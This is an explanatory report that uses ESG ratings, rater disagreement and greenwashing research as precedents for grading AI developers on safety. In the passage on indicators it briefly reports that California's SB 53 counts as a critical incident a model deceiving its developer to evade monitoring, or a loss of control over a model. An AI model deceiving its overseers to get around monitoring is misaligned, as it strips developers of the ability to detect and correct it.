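# ESG Ratings and Greenwashing as Precedents for AI Safety Ratings

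## What are ESG ratings, and why compare them with AI safety ratings?

An ESG rating is a grade or score that a specialist firm gives a company for its environmental, social and governance conduct, or for its exposure to risks from those areas. The environmental part covers topics such as carbon emissions and water use, and the social part covers topics such as workplace safety and data privacy. Governance is how the company is run, including its board, executive pay and accounts. Investors buy these ratings to learn about conduct they cannot inspect themselves.

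An AI safety rating applies the same idea to companies that build AI models. It is a published score or grade of how well a developer manages the risks of its systems. A few non-profits, including the Future of Life Institute, already publish such grades. ESG ratings are older and far more widely used, and their problems have had time to become public. This makes them a useful precedent for anyone who wants to tie money or legal advantages to a developer's safety grade.

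The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines an ESG rating as an opinion, a score, or both, on the ESG characteristics, ESG risk exposure or impact of an organisation or financial product. The rating must be based on an established method and a defined ranking system, but it counts as an ESG rating whatever it is called. An analyst is directly involved in producing an opinion, while a rule-based model produces a score without substantial further input from an analyst. A table of raw emissions data is neither, so the regulation does not cover it.

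The main customers for ESG ratings are pension funds, insurers, asset managers and banks. In October 2025 the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, surveyed 13 large asset managers and one asset owner, which together manage about $28 trillion. Pfaff and Utermarck (2026) report in *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* that 11 of the 14 used outside ratings or scores, mostly to comply with their clients' investment mandates and to press companies on their conduct. The average respondent in this small sample subscribed to about six providers of ESG ratings and data. Companies also buy ratings, to learn about their own risks or to support their claims of good behaviour.

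### How a rater builds a grade

MSCI, the provider that the survey's respondents used most, publishes its method. Other raters follow broadly similar stages but use their own topics and scales. At Sustainalytics, for example, a higher number is worse because it means more risk.

According to MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024), a rating starts with raw data from the company's financial and sustainability reports, government and academic datasets, and the news. Analysts turn this data into indicators, the individual items that the rater scores. Some indicators describe the company's exposure to a risk, which depends on its line of business and where it operates, and others describe its management of that risk. For example, MSCI puts the average fatality rate in coal mining at 0.45 per 1,000 employees in underground mines and 0.13 in surface mines, and converts rates like these into an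 exposure score from 0 to 10. An underground operator therefore needs stronger safety management than a surface operator to reach the same result.

Indicators feed into topic scores. MSCI has 33 topics, which it calls Key Issues. It scores every company on the six governance topics, but on only two to seven of the 27 environmental and social ones, depending mainly on the industry. Each environmental or social topic gets a score from 0 to 10 that compares how well the company manages the issue with how exposed it is to it. For governance, every company starts with a 10 and loses points for its shortcomings.

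Then come the weights. If *s* stands for the score on a topic and *w* for the weight of that topic, and the weights add up to 1, the company's average is

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

The weights differ by industry. Pfaff and Utermarck give MSCI's weights for electric utilities as 47% environmental, 17% social and 36% governance, and for banks as 13%, 54% and 33%. A hypothetical company that scores 8 on environmental, 5 on social and 4 on governance matters would average 6.05 with the utility weights but 5.06 with the bank weights for the same conduct.

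Finally, MSCI rescales the average against the company's industry peers and divides the resulting 0-to-10 scale into seven equal bands, from AAA at the top to CCC at the bottom. An oil company rated AAA has therefore done well by the standards of oil companies. Suppose the benchmark scores in our invented utility's industry run from 3 to 7. On a straight-line rescaling, its 6.05 becomes about 7.6, which is an AA. If the benchmarks ran from 5 to 9, the same 6.05 would become about 2.6, which is a B.

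The rater also has to decide how to treat data that companies don't report. Tayan's *ESG Ratings*, a review of the industry from Stanford's business school, notes that MSCI appears to fill gaps with the industry average, while FTSE Russell, another rater, assumes the worst.

### Two things a grade might measure

Most ESG ratings measure how social and environmental pressures could affect a company's finances. Tayan contrasts this with another view of ESG, in which a rating measures how the company affects its workers, its neighbours and the environment. Most people who hear that a company has a good ESG rating probably assume the second view and take the rating to mean that the company does little harm. In the trade, a rating of financial risk alone is said to use "single materiality". A rating that uses "double materiality" also covers the company's effect on the world.

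A company can reduce its financial risk while making its impact on others worse. For example, the owners of a bottling plant threatened by drought might drill deeper wells, which would secure the plant's supply for decades but leave the village next door with less water. A rater of financial risk could fairly raise the company's grade, while a rater of impact should lower it.

MSCI is open about which of these it does. It explains on its website that its ratings are not "a general measure of corporate 'goodness'". Fund buyers may not know this. Tayan quotes MSCI's chief executive, who told *Bloomberg Businessweek* that ordinary investors "for sure don't understand that" when asked whether they did.

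The same choice arises for AI safety ratings. A developer's shareholders may care mainly about lawsuits and lost customers, while a government cares about harm to everyone else. Interest in AI safety ratings comes mostly from concern about harm to others, so a grade that tracked only the developer's financial risk would leave out what its public users want to know.

### Claims, frameworks and indicators

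Greenwashing is making a company, product or fund look environmentally or socially better than it is. The EU's three financial supervisors share a definition that covers statements, actions or communications that "do not clearly and fairly reflect the underlying sustainability profile" of a company, product or service (*ESAs call for enhanced supervision and improved market practice on sustainability-related claims*, 2024, published by ESMA, the securities markets supervisor). The definition does not mention intent, so an unclear statement made in good faith can qualify. The AI counterpart is safetywashing, which means presenting work or conduct as an advance in AI safety when it is not.

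Much of the public information about a developer's safety work is in its safety framework, a published policy on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that twelve companies had one. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help in making a biological weapon, and commits the developer to test for them. If a model comes close to having such a capability, the framework requires tighter security against theft of the model, limits on its use and, in many cases, a halt to release or development. These documents change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists five new versions of Anthropic's framework since February 2026.

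California's Senate Bill 53 now requires the biggest developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The bill's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

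A rater can score a company on two kinds of indicators. A disclosure indicator covers what the company publishes or promises, and a performance indicator covers what it did or what resulted. In ESG, whether a company has published a workplace safety policy is a disclosure indicator, and the injury rate at its plants is a performance indicator. For an AI developer, a disclosure indicator might be whether it has published a safety framework, and a performance indicator might be how many critical safety incidents it has had. Under SB 53, these incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside of a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

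A rater can check in a minute whether an AI developer has a framework, but cannot learn from the state which developers had incidents. Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the law exempts those reports from public-records requests. The office's yearly summaries, due from January 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated. There may be good security reasons for these limits.

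### Hidden effort and rating-linked rewards

Suppose a government wants more work on AI safety and is ready to pay for it. It faces the problem of hidden effort, because it cannot directly observe how much safety work a developer does or how good that work is. One developer might spend six months trying to get a new model to reveal dangerous knowledge, while another might spend a week on it and not try very hard. Both can then publish a summary that reports testing and no serious concerns, and the two summaries may look much alike. An investor who wants more safety work has the same problem.

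The obvious solution is to pay developers according to a rating, which the payer can see. A rater studies the developers and publishes their grades. But each developer then has a reason to raise its grade in the cheapest way, whether through real safety work or better paperwork. How well the scheme works depends on how closely grades track safety effort, and the payer can't check this because it can't observe the effort, which is why it wanted a rating.

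A rating-linked reward is any money, cheaper finance, contract or legal advantage that depends on a rating. An investor might put more capital into well-graded AI developers, or lend to them on better terms. Pfaff and Utermarck describe existing loans on which the borrower pays less interest as its ESG rating improves. A government or a large company might also prefer well-graded suppliers when it buys AI systems. The European Union acknowledges in its regulation that buyers already use ESG ratings in procurement and supply chains.

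Tax relief, or some protection from lawsuits, would be a bigger step. The closest known ESG example is a proposed legal label. Under a plan the European Commission put forward in November 2025, an ESG rating above the average for a fund's investment universe could help the fund qualify for a category called "ESG Basics".

None of these rewards is established practice for AI developers. An investor may well look at published safety grades already, but purchasing preferences, tax breaks and liability shields based on such grades are still only proposals. SB 53 relies on duties and civil penalties and does not use grades.

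### Why ESG is the closer precedent

ESG raters have tried to combine many kinds of conduct into one grade. The OECD's *Behind ESG ratings* draws on more than 2,000 metrics from just eight major rating products. There is no natural unit for comparing a tonne of carbon with an independent board member. AI safety raters face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They have to choose a number for how much extra security against theft makes up for weaker testing on biological weapons.

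The rated company also controls much of the evidence. *ESG Ratings Process* (2022) says that MSCI judges how a company manages its risks using corporate documents, government data, journals and news, and that it accepts only public information from the company. MSCI therefore learns what a company hasn't published only if a regulator or journalist obtains it. AI developers have at least as much control over the evidence. Even under SB 53, they may redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, provided they explain why.

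The amount of money that relies on ESG information depends on what one counts, but even the smallest figure here is enough to make a company care about its rating. The European Union cites the investors who have signed the UN-supported Principles for Responsible Investment and manage over €120 trillion, but that figure covers all their assets, whether or not ESG ratings influenced how they were invested. MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely* gives an older estimate of $30 trillion relying "in some way" on ESG information. Tayan reports a much narrower Bank of America figure of over $200 billion invested in ESG bond funds between 2019 and 2022.

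ESG ratings seem a closer precedent for AI safety ratings than credit ratings do, even though credit ratings are older, use the same style of letter grades, and support a great deal of finance. A credit rating predicts one event. Kumar, Hiremath and colleagues, writing for a research institute at the London School of Economics, point out that a borrower either defaults or does not, so anyone can count the defaults later. If a tenth of an agency's top-rated bonds failed within a year, its ratings would clearly have been badly wrong. This may be why the ratings of the two biggest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, correlate at 0.99, where 1 would be perfect agreement. ESG raters agree far less. Kumar and colleagues argue that ESG ratings have no single outcome to count, which they regard as a strength because different investors want to know different things. It also means that a bad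 ESG rater can stay in business for a long time before anyone proves its ratings are bad.

Like ESG ratings, AI safety ratings are hard to check against outcomes, and for severe risks they may be even harder to check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the careless developer would still have a 90% chance of having caused no catastrophe, compared with 99% for the careful one. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence about which developer was careful, or about whether the rater had graded them correctly.

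## How much do ESG ratings disagree, and why?

Researchers have mostly compared ESG raters with each other, because no single outcome can show whether a rating was right. If two raters give the same company very different scores in the same year, either at least one is wrong or they are measuring different things.

Chatterji, Durand and colleagues (2016), in *Do ratings of firms converge?*, found evidence that raters chose different things to measure and measured the same things inconsistently. The researchers had only a small part of the data behind the ratings, so they could not tell how much each problem mattered.

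Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, obtained much more of that data. They asked six raters (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) for their ratings and all the underlying indicators. They then studied the 924 companies that all six had rated in 2014. They chose that year because it gave them the largest sample that included KLD, which many academic studies had relied on. They got very similar results using 2017 data without KLD. The market has changed since then, and Moody's stopped selling stand-alone ESG ratings in 2024.

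### How far apart the ratings are

The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54 across the fifteen pairs and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Sustainalytics and Moody's agreed the most.

If both raters' scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that a company in one rater's top quarter has about a 50% chance of being in the other's. Random ratings would give 25%, and the 0.99 correlation between the two biggest credit raters would give about 93%. The figure is about 61% for the ESG pair that agreed most and 42% for the pair that agreed least. If a government gave a tax break to every company in the top quarter, about half of those companies would lose it if the government switched from one typical rater to another.

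Berg and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of how reliable a whole group of judges is. The six raters scored 0.55. Researchers usually want at least 0.8, and treat 0.667 as the minimum for a tentative conclusion.

The raters agreed most on the environment, where their scores had an average correlation of 0.53, less on social matters (0.42), and least on governance (0.30). The low agreement on governance is surprising, because much of the information is public. For example, anyone can look up whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, yet the raters' scores on this had a correlation of only 0.59. The correlation was 0.92 for membership in the UN Global Compact, a scheme in which companies pledge to follow certain principles. On lobbying, the scores from Sustainalytics and Moody's were negatively correlated, so a company that did well with one tended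 to do badly with the other.

Raters disagree much more about some companies than others. In an earlier draft, Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon (2020) put all six ratings on a common scale and measured how far each company's ratings were from that company's average. The typical distance was about half a standard deviation. It was 0.18 for the 25 companies the raters agreed on most, including Heineken and the Bank of Nova Scotia, and 1.26 for the most disputed company. Very few companies were in the top fifth, or the bottom fifth, of all six ratings. The disagreement was about as large in every industry and region.

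A rater's score for the same company and year can also change. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner found that Refinitiv had changed many of the scores it had published for earlier years. In the revised data, companies with better scores also had higher stock returns, but the original data showed no such link. Tests of whether a rating predicts something therefore need to use the scores as they stood at the time.

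### Three sources of disagreement

Berg and colleagues divide rating divergence into three parts. Scope divergence arises when raters cover different topics, such as when only one considers lobbying. Measurement divergence arises when they cover the same topic but measure it differently. One rater might judge a company's treatment of its workers by staff turnover, and another by how many workers take it to court. Weight divergence arises when raters disagree about how much each topic should count.

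Suppose Rater A gives a company 80 for emissions and 60 for labour and counts the two equally, so its rating is 70. Rater B gives the same company 50 for emissions, 60 for labour and 20 for lobbying, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Its rating is

0.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 44

We can explain the 26-point gap by turning A's rating into B's one step at a time. If A adopts B's emissions score of 50, its rating falls to 55, so measurement accounts for 15 points. If A then adds lobbying and gives all three topics equal weight, its rating falls to 43.3, so scope accounts for 11.7 points. Finally, adopting B's weights raises the rating to 44, so weights narrow the gap slightly and account for −0.7 points.

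The order of the steps matters. Suppose we change the scope first, then the weights, and the measurement last:

| Source of the gap | Measurement, scope, weights | Scope, weights, measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| Scope | 11.7 | 16.7 |
| Weights | −0.7 | −2.7 |
| Total | 26.0 | 26.0 |

Changing the order changes the biggest source of disagreement from measurement to scope, even though the company and the raters are the same. Any percentage split like this depends partly on the method used to calculate it.

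### Sorting 709 indicators

To do this for real ratings, Berg and colleagues first had to work out which indicators covered the same topic. The six raters used 709 indicators between them, from 38 at Moody's to 282 at Refinitiv, and each organised them in its own way. The researchers sorted them into 64 topics, creating one whenever at least two raters had an indicator for it. Under water, for example, they put Refinitiv's indicator for water recycling, Sustainalytics' for how much water a company uses relative to its size, and MSCI's for how it manages water shortages. All three are reasonable things to look at, but a company could easily do well on one and badly on another.

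Only ten of the topics appeared in all six ratings, including water, energy, product safety, and health and safety. Only three raters scored companies on tax. When an indicator had no counterpart at any other rater, the researchers treated it as a separate topic.

They then estimated the weight each rater gave each topic by finding the weights that best reproduced its published ratings. A simple weighted average explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in scores, depending on the rater. The weights differed a lot between raters. KLD gave the most weight to climate risk, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's gave the most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices.

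With the topics and weights in hand, they could split the gap between any two ratings of a company. The scope part comes from topics that only one of the two raters covers. The measurement part is the gap that would remain on the shared topics if both raters used the same weights. The weight part is whatever is left. If Δ is the total gap and Δₖ is the part from one source, the share of that source across all 924 companies is

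share of *k* = Cov(Δₖ, Δ) / Var(Δ)

The variance, Var, measures how much the gap varies across companies, and the covariance, Cov, measures how much one part of the gap moves with the whole. The three shares add up to 100%, and a share can be negative if that source tends to narrow the gap, as the weights did in the example.

On average over the fifteen pairs, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weights for 6%. As a check, the researchers sorted the indicators into 26 topics drawn up by an accounting standards body, and measurement's share rose to 60%. When they used a different statistical method, scope became as important as measurement. Weights mattered little in every check. Measurement and scope clearly both matter a great deal, but the size of the gap between them is less certain.

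MSCI has a large influence on the scope figure. It was the only rater in the sample with explicit exposure scores, which Berg and colleagues count as extra topics, although they work more like weights that vary by company. Scope accounts for an average of 68% of the divergence in the five pairs that include MSCI. In the ten pairs that don't, scope accounts for 23% and measurement for 67%.

An investor who disagrees with a rater's priorities can buy the rater's topic scores and apply its own weights to them. But weights account for only a small share of the disagreement between raters, so most of it would remain even if the investor applied the same weights to every rater's scores. Berg and colleagues think raters can legitimately differ over which topics matter, since their customers differ too. They are more worried about differences in measurement, because ratings should rest on facts that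 others can check.

The disagreement also sends companies mixed signals. A mine operator that improves its safety training may gain points with a rater that counts training sessions but none with one that counts injuries. Berg and colleagues warn that a company facing such signals may invest less in improving. And if the chief executive's bonus depends on one rating, the executive may work on that rating and neglect problems it doesn't capture.

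### The rater effect

Part of the measurement divergence is systematic, not random. If a rater scores a company higher on water than other raters do, it is likely to score the company higher on labour practices too. This is the rater effect, which psychologists call the halo effect.

Berg and colleagues tested whether a rater's overall view of a company affects its scores on individual topics. They pooled the scores on all the topics that the raters had in common and measured how well different pieces of information predicted them. The company's identity alone explained 22% of the variation. Adding an adjustment for every combination of company and rater raised this to 38%. The adjustment captures whether, say, one rater generally thinks better of Heineken than the others do. When they also allowed for the company's general standing on each topic, the same adjustment raised the figure from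 47% to 62%. A rater's overall view of a company therefore explains about 15% of the variation in topic scores, although some of that gain is automatic because extra variables never worsen a statistical model's fit.

A second test used only one rater's scores at a time. If a rater judged each topic separately, the researchers would need most of its topics to reproduce its overall rating. For S&P Global, a tenth of the topics was enough to explain 75% of the rating. This tendency for a few topics to explain much of the overall rating was weakest for KLD and MSCI.

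Berg and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the rater effect but don't establish its cause. First, raters often assign each analyst to a set of companies rather than to a topic, so an analyst who admires a company may score it generously on everything. The second explanation, which came from their conversations with S&P Global, is that some raters send companies a questionnaire and won't give a good score on any question left blank. A company that doesn't fill in the questionnaire then gets low scores on many unrelated topics, whatever it does in practice.

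Either way, a long list of topic scores contains less information than it seems to, because twenty scores from an analyst who likes the company partly repeat one opinion. This also makes the problem harder to fix by averaging. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) estimates that noise makes up more than 60% of a score, but finds that statistical methods for combining raters' scores can recover some real information.

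### Why more disclosure may not help

Missing data is a plausible explanation for the disagreement, since raters fill the gaps in different ways. If companies published more, raters would have less to guess.

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that the more a company disclosed about its ESG conduct, the more raters disagreed about it. The American Accounting Association's one-page summary of the study, *Corporate ESG Disclosure Gives ESG Raters More Information to Disagree About*, adds that raters disagreed more about outcomes than about inputs. This may be because outcomes need more interpretation. A rater can easily check whether a company has a safety policy. Suppose, though, that a company reports four deaths this year after nine last year, in an industry where most companies of its size have two. One rater may raise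 its score for improving, while another may lower it for having more deaths than its peers.

Companies whose ESG ratings disagreed more also had more volatile share prices and were less likely to raise outside funding.

Kimbrough and colleagues found less disagreement about companies that voluntarily published ESG reports, which seems to conflict with Christensen and colleagues' result. In *ESG Reporting Divergence*, Cheng, Lou and Yang (2023) compared American companies' ESG reports and found that raters disagreed more about companies whose reports were less like those of others. They also found that two companies' reports were more alike when both followed the same reporting framework. So having companies report the same things in the same way may reduce disagreement, even if longer reports alone do not.

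Raters can easily agree on whether a company has signed a pledge or published a policy, but they find it harder to agree on results, which are usually what the public cares about. Someone designing a rating could therefore get high agreement by scoring only pledges and policies, but the rating would not measure results.

### When disagreement is useful

Azarmsa and Shapiro (2026) argue in *The Market for ESG Ratings* that disagreement, which we have so far treated as a fault, can also be a sign that raters are giving investors more information. They base this on a mathematical model of how raters compete, which they illustrate with a simple example.

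Suppose an investor is deciding whether to fund a project, and cares about its environmental and social performance as well as its profit. Environmental and social performance are each equally likely to be good or bad, independently of each other. Two raters can investigate, each with limited effort. A specialist puts all its effort into one topic and always finds out whether performance there is good. A generalist splits its effort between both topics and recognises good performance on each only half the time. Raters are honest, and in the basic model they never give a high mark to bad performance.

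If the project is good on both topics, an environmental specialist and a social specialist will always discover this, but two generalists will do so only about 56% of the time. Both generalists miss good performance on a given topic with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, so at least one of them recognises it with probability ¾. The probability that they recognise it on both topics is therefore ¾ × ¾ = 9/16.

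Yet the specialists disagree more. Their marks have a correlation of zero because they cover unrelated topics. The generalists' correlation in this example is about 0.30, using Azarmsa and Shapiro's measure, which compares what each rater's marks imply about the project's overall ESG performance. A regulator who looked only at correlations would prefer the generalists, although they miss 44% of the good projects. Azarmsa and Shapiro prove that, in their model, having raters specialise in different topics always gives investors the most information and results in the lowest agreement.

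But raters also have to sell their ratings, so they don't always choose to specialise. In the example, the project makes a profit of 120. Its ESG performance is worth 100 to the investor if it is good on both topics and −200 otherwise, and either value is multiplied by the weight the investor puts on ESG.

With a weight of 1, the project is worth 220 if it is good on both topics and −80 otherwise. If the investor buys only the environmental specialist's rating and the mark is high, the social side is still a coin toss. The project is then worth (220 − 80) / 2 = 70 on average, so the investor goes ahead. One specialist's rating is therefore useful on its own. The investor buys both ratings, and each specialist can charge 20, the value its rating adds to the other's. Both raters specialise because one that switched to generalising would add nothing to the remaining specialist's rating and could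 charge nothing.

With a weight of 3, the project is worth 420 if it is good on both topics and −480 if it isn't. After a high environmental mark alone, its average value is now −30, so the investor doesn't invest. One specialist's rating is therefore worthless without the other's. Together the two are worth 105, but the rater that sets its price first can charge the whole 105 and leave the second with nothing. The second rater does better as a generalist, because it will sometimes find good performance on both topics, which makes its rating worth 26.25 on its own. Once the second rater generalises, the first does too, and the value of their combined ratings falls from 105 to about 59, so an investor who cares more about ESG can end up with worse information about it.

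Greenwashing can have the same effect. At a weight of 1.5, the project is worth 270 if it is good on both topics and −180 if it isn't. Without greenwashing, a project with a single high mark is worth 45 on average, and the raters specialise. If companies disguise 30% of their bad performance as good, that average falls to about −7, while a project with high marks on both topics is still worth about 86. The investor will then want to see both marks, so a lone specialist's rating has no value, and the raters generalise. In the model, greenwashing therefore makes each mark less reliable and can lead raters to duplicate each other's work. If it becomes too common, investors won't buy ratings at all.

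### What the model covers

Azarmsa and Shapiro use these results to advise against standardising ratings. In their summary of the paper, they say that regulators shouldn't make lower disagreement a goal in itself. If rules push raters towards the same topics, methods and data, correlations between ratings may rise while investors learn less. They support requiring raters to explain what they measure and how. They also want better disclosure from companies, because it leaves less room for greenwashing and so encourages raters to specialise.

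Berg, Jay and colleagues also oppose standardising ratings, though for different reasons. They fear that a standard would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate, and that raters would stop trying to improve it. They would instead standardise what companies report, and have raters present their scores under a common list of topics. Raters would then have less reason to disagree about facts, though their opinions could still differ.

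Azarmsa and Shapiro suggest that the 38% of disagreement that Berg and colleagues attribute to scope could reflect specialisation, the useful kind of disagreement. That figure probably overstates how much specialisation there is. Much of it comes from MSCI's exposure scores, and without MSCI, scope accounts for only 23%. Azarmsa and Shapiro themselves note that most ESG raters are generalists. Some specialists exist, such as CDP, which rates environmental performance, but CDP was not among the six raters in the data.

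Their argument also applies to some of the 56% that comes from measurement. In an extension of the model, the raters measure a single topic in two imperfect ways. For workplace safety, one rater might count injuries while the other counts training sessions. An investor who sees both measures learns more than one who sees the same measure twice, so this kind of disagreement is useful too.

But the model doesn't justify factual errors. When two raters disagree about whether the chief executive chairs the board, at least one is wrong or using old data, and the disagreement doesn't help investors. The model also doesn't justify the rater effect, in which an analyst's general opinion replaces evidence about a topic. Berg and colleagues' figures don't show how much of the 56% comes from such errors and how much from sensible differences in method. The model doesn't cover the 6% that comes from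 weights, because its raters never combine their marks into an overall grade.

The model assumes that the investor buys both ratings and reads the marks topic by topic, which is how disagreement becomes useful. A government that based a reward, such as a tax break, on one rater's overall grade would lose this benefit. If the rater specialized in some topics, its grade would leave out the others, and companies could neglect those without losing the tax break.

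## Do ESG ratings reward good conduct or good reporting?

ESG raters could all agree and still be wrong about how companies behave. Researchers have checked scores against records of pollution, fines, spills and other conduct, and have mostly found that the scores depend much more on what companies publish and promise than on what they do. The clearest exception is the marks a rater gives against a company, which have predicted later trouble.

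### How publishing can raise a score

Many indicators record only whether something exists. LSEG, which bought Refinitiv in 2021 and now publishes its scores, records whether a company has a policy to improve its energy efficiency. A company can get a yes by writing the policy, without saving any energy. The answer also does little to distinguish companies, since it was yes 92% of the time in the data on large European companies collected for *What you see is not what you get* (Kathan, Utz and colleagues, 2025).

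According to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the OECD's 2025 study, 68% of ESG metrics cover companies' self-reported policies and activities. Another 30% cover outputs such as emissions, accidents and pay gaps, but only 17% of all the metrics measure outputs in numbers. *The limitations of ESG data* (Electronics Watch, 2025) reports that companies supply more than 80% of the data on labour and human rights. The OECD warned that metrics like these could encourage companies to tick boxes instead of preventing harm.

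These percentages are based on the number of metrics. The OECD did not study how raters weight each metric, so a rater could give one emissions figure more influence than twenty policies. But an earlier OECD report found that raters appeared to put less weight on environmental harm than on whether companies disclosed policies and targets (reported in Jessop, 2021).

Companies can also gain points by publishing missing data, depending on how the rater treats the gaps. Suppose a rater scores a company on ten items, each out of 100, and the company reports only four of them, with an average score of 70. A rater that assumes the worst, as FTSE Russell does, gives the other six a zero, so the company averages 28. A rater that fills the gaps with an industry average of 50 gives it 58. If the company then publishes the six missing figures, which score only 30 each, both raters give it 46. Publishing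 these poor results raises its score by 18 points with the first rater and lowers it by 12 with the second.

The first rule encourages companies to be open, which is its purpose, but it lets a score rise when conduct hasn't changed. The second gives companies a reason to publish only good news. That incentive may help to explain a finding about MSCI, which appears to use the industry average. Tayan describes an analysis by the investment firm D. E. Shaw of MSCI's scores for the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies. Companies that began to disclose more, for example by publishing their carbon emissions, were significantly more likely to be upgraded afterwards, although their performance had not necessarily changed.

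Overall, the scores rose by 18% between January 2015 and December 2021. D. E. Shaw attributed 6 percentage points of the increase to extra disclosure, changes in MSCI's weights and changes in the index's membership. It called the other 12 points grade inflation and did not explain them.

Journalists at Bloomberg reviewed the reasons MSCI gave for 155 upgrades. MSCI often upgraded companies for basic practices, such as surveying their employees, and rarely for substantial steps such as cutting carbon emissions. It upgraded half of the companies only because it had changed its method.

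### Why large companies score well

A company with a sustainability department can publish more and answer more of a rater's questions than a small company can. In *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data*, Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel (2023) still found a bias towards large companies that Drempetic and colleagues had reported in 2020 in an older version of the same database, although Refinitiv said that it had minimised the problem. Mirova's *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets* adds that the 2023 study measured size by employees, assets, market value and revenue, and that the bias had grown since 2019.

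Large companies can afford better filters and safer machinery, so a link between size and score doesn't prove that the scores are unfair. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy at the University of Pennsylvania studied S&P Global's environmental scores and found that larger companies scored higher even after an adjustment for their emissions. Cleaner production therefore doesn't seem to explain the link, though some other kind of good conduct might.

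The bias is also uneven. *The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency* (2022) found that larger companies tended to score higher with every rater it covered, but the tendency was much stronger with some raters than others. In many combinations of rater and industry, size made no significant difference.

### Pollution, fines and spills

The most direct test of a score is whether companies that do well on it go on to cause less harm. *How Well do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2008) applied this test to KLD's environmental ratings of 588 American companies between 1991 and 2003. KLD marked each company yes or no on seven "strengths", such as a strong pollution prevention programme, and seven "concerns", such as hazardous waste or recent fines. The paper compared these marks with government records of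 toxic emissions, penalties and major spills that became public up to about two years later, adjusting for each company's size and industry.

Companies with more concerns did worse on all of these measures:

| Later outcome | Sample average | With one more concern | The same, allowing for the company's earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | – | nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
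| Value of penalties | $2,040 | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Penalties per year | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill | 14.0% | 16.6% | 16.1% |

The last column controls for the company's earlier emissions, to address the objection that polluters simply go on polluting. Much of the effect on emissions disappears, but some remains, so KLD's analysts had apparently noticed something that the earlier figures did not show.

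The number of strengths did not significantly predict any of these outcomes. The test only counted harm, so it could miss some real strengths, such as inventing a cleaner product. But a good pollution prevention programme should reduce pollution, and KLD's credit for having one did not predict significantly lower emissions, penalties or spills.

Even KLD's concerns were a rough guide. KLD had marked only 53% of the 32 companies with the highest emissions relative to their sales as having substantial emissions. It did better with the 31 biggest polluters in absolute terms, marking 81% of them.

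An investor could also have predicted a company's emissions better from its past emissions than from KLD's marks. A statistical model using past emissions, company size and industry explained 83.1% of the variation in companies' emissions. Adding all fourteen KLD marks raised this to 83.2%. A model with KLD's marks but no past emissions explained 74.5%. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that KLD should have given much more weight to companies' records.

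### Promises and results

KLD's strength scores mixed promises with achievements, so they can't show which of the two failed to predict conduct. *Tilting the wrong firms* (Bams and van der Kroft, 2022) separates them, using data on 7,232 companies worldwide from 2003 to 2020. It sorts 169 of Refinitiv's metrics into promises (reports, policies, activities and targets) and results (measured performance and controversies).

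They then ranked each company against others in the same industry and year, once on promises and once on results. One company outranks another only if it does at least as well on every metric and better on at least one. Its score is the number of companies it outranks minus the number that outrank it. With this method, they didn't have to decide how much each metric should count.

Finally, they estimated how a company's published ESG rating depends on the two scores:

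rating = *a* + *b*₁ × promises + *b*₂ × results + controls

The controls include the company's size, industry and country. For Refinitiv's ratings, *b*₁ (promises) was 0.33 and *b*₂ (results) was −0.05, with everything measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a company that climbs from the middle of its industry to the top sixth on promises gains a third of a standard deviation in its rating. The same climb on results lowers its rating so slightly that it is safer to say Refinitiv's ratings hardly depended on results than that they rewarded bad conduct. The ratings of MSCI and FTSE Russell also rose with promises, and their link with results was either negative or insignificant, depending on the controls.

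A rating of promises would still be useful if companies kept them. Bams and van der Kroft checked this by comparing each year's results with the promises of the previous 15 years. Companies that had promised more went on to have worse results overall. The promises didn't necessarily cause this, since a company with a serious pollution problem has more reason than others to write a pollution policy and may still have the problem years later.

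The sorting is also open to dispute, because it counts safety training as a promise even though training costs money and may prevent injuries. Bams and van der Kroft reply that such activities are often cheap and superficial, and that companies' scores for activities had a correlation of 0.70 with their scores for policies. Company size is another problem, because large companies get more press coverage and so more recorded controversies. The researchers adjusted for size in several ways but accept that they could not remove this problem completely.

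### Greenwashing cases

A third test is whether companies with high scores are less likely to face accusations of greenwashing. Kathan and colleagues had assistants search the web, social media and campaign groups' sites for accusations against 848 companies in the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large European companies, between 2015 and 2023. They kept 417 cases, counting at most one per company per year.

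Cases were far more common among high scorers. When the researchers divided their yearly observations into four equal groups by LSEG score, 1.6% of those in the lowest group had a case, compared with 2.6% in the second, 7.4% in the third and 16.8% in the highest.

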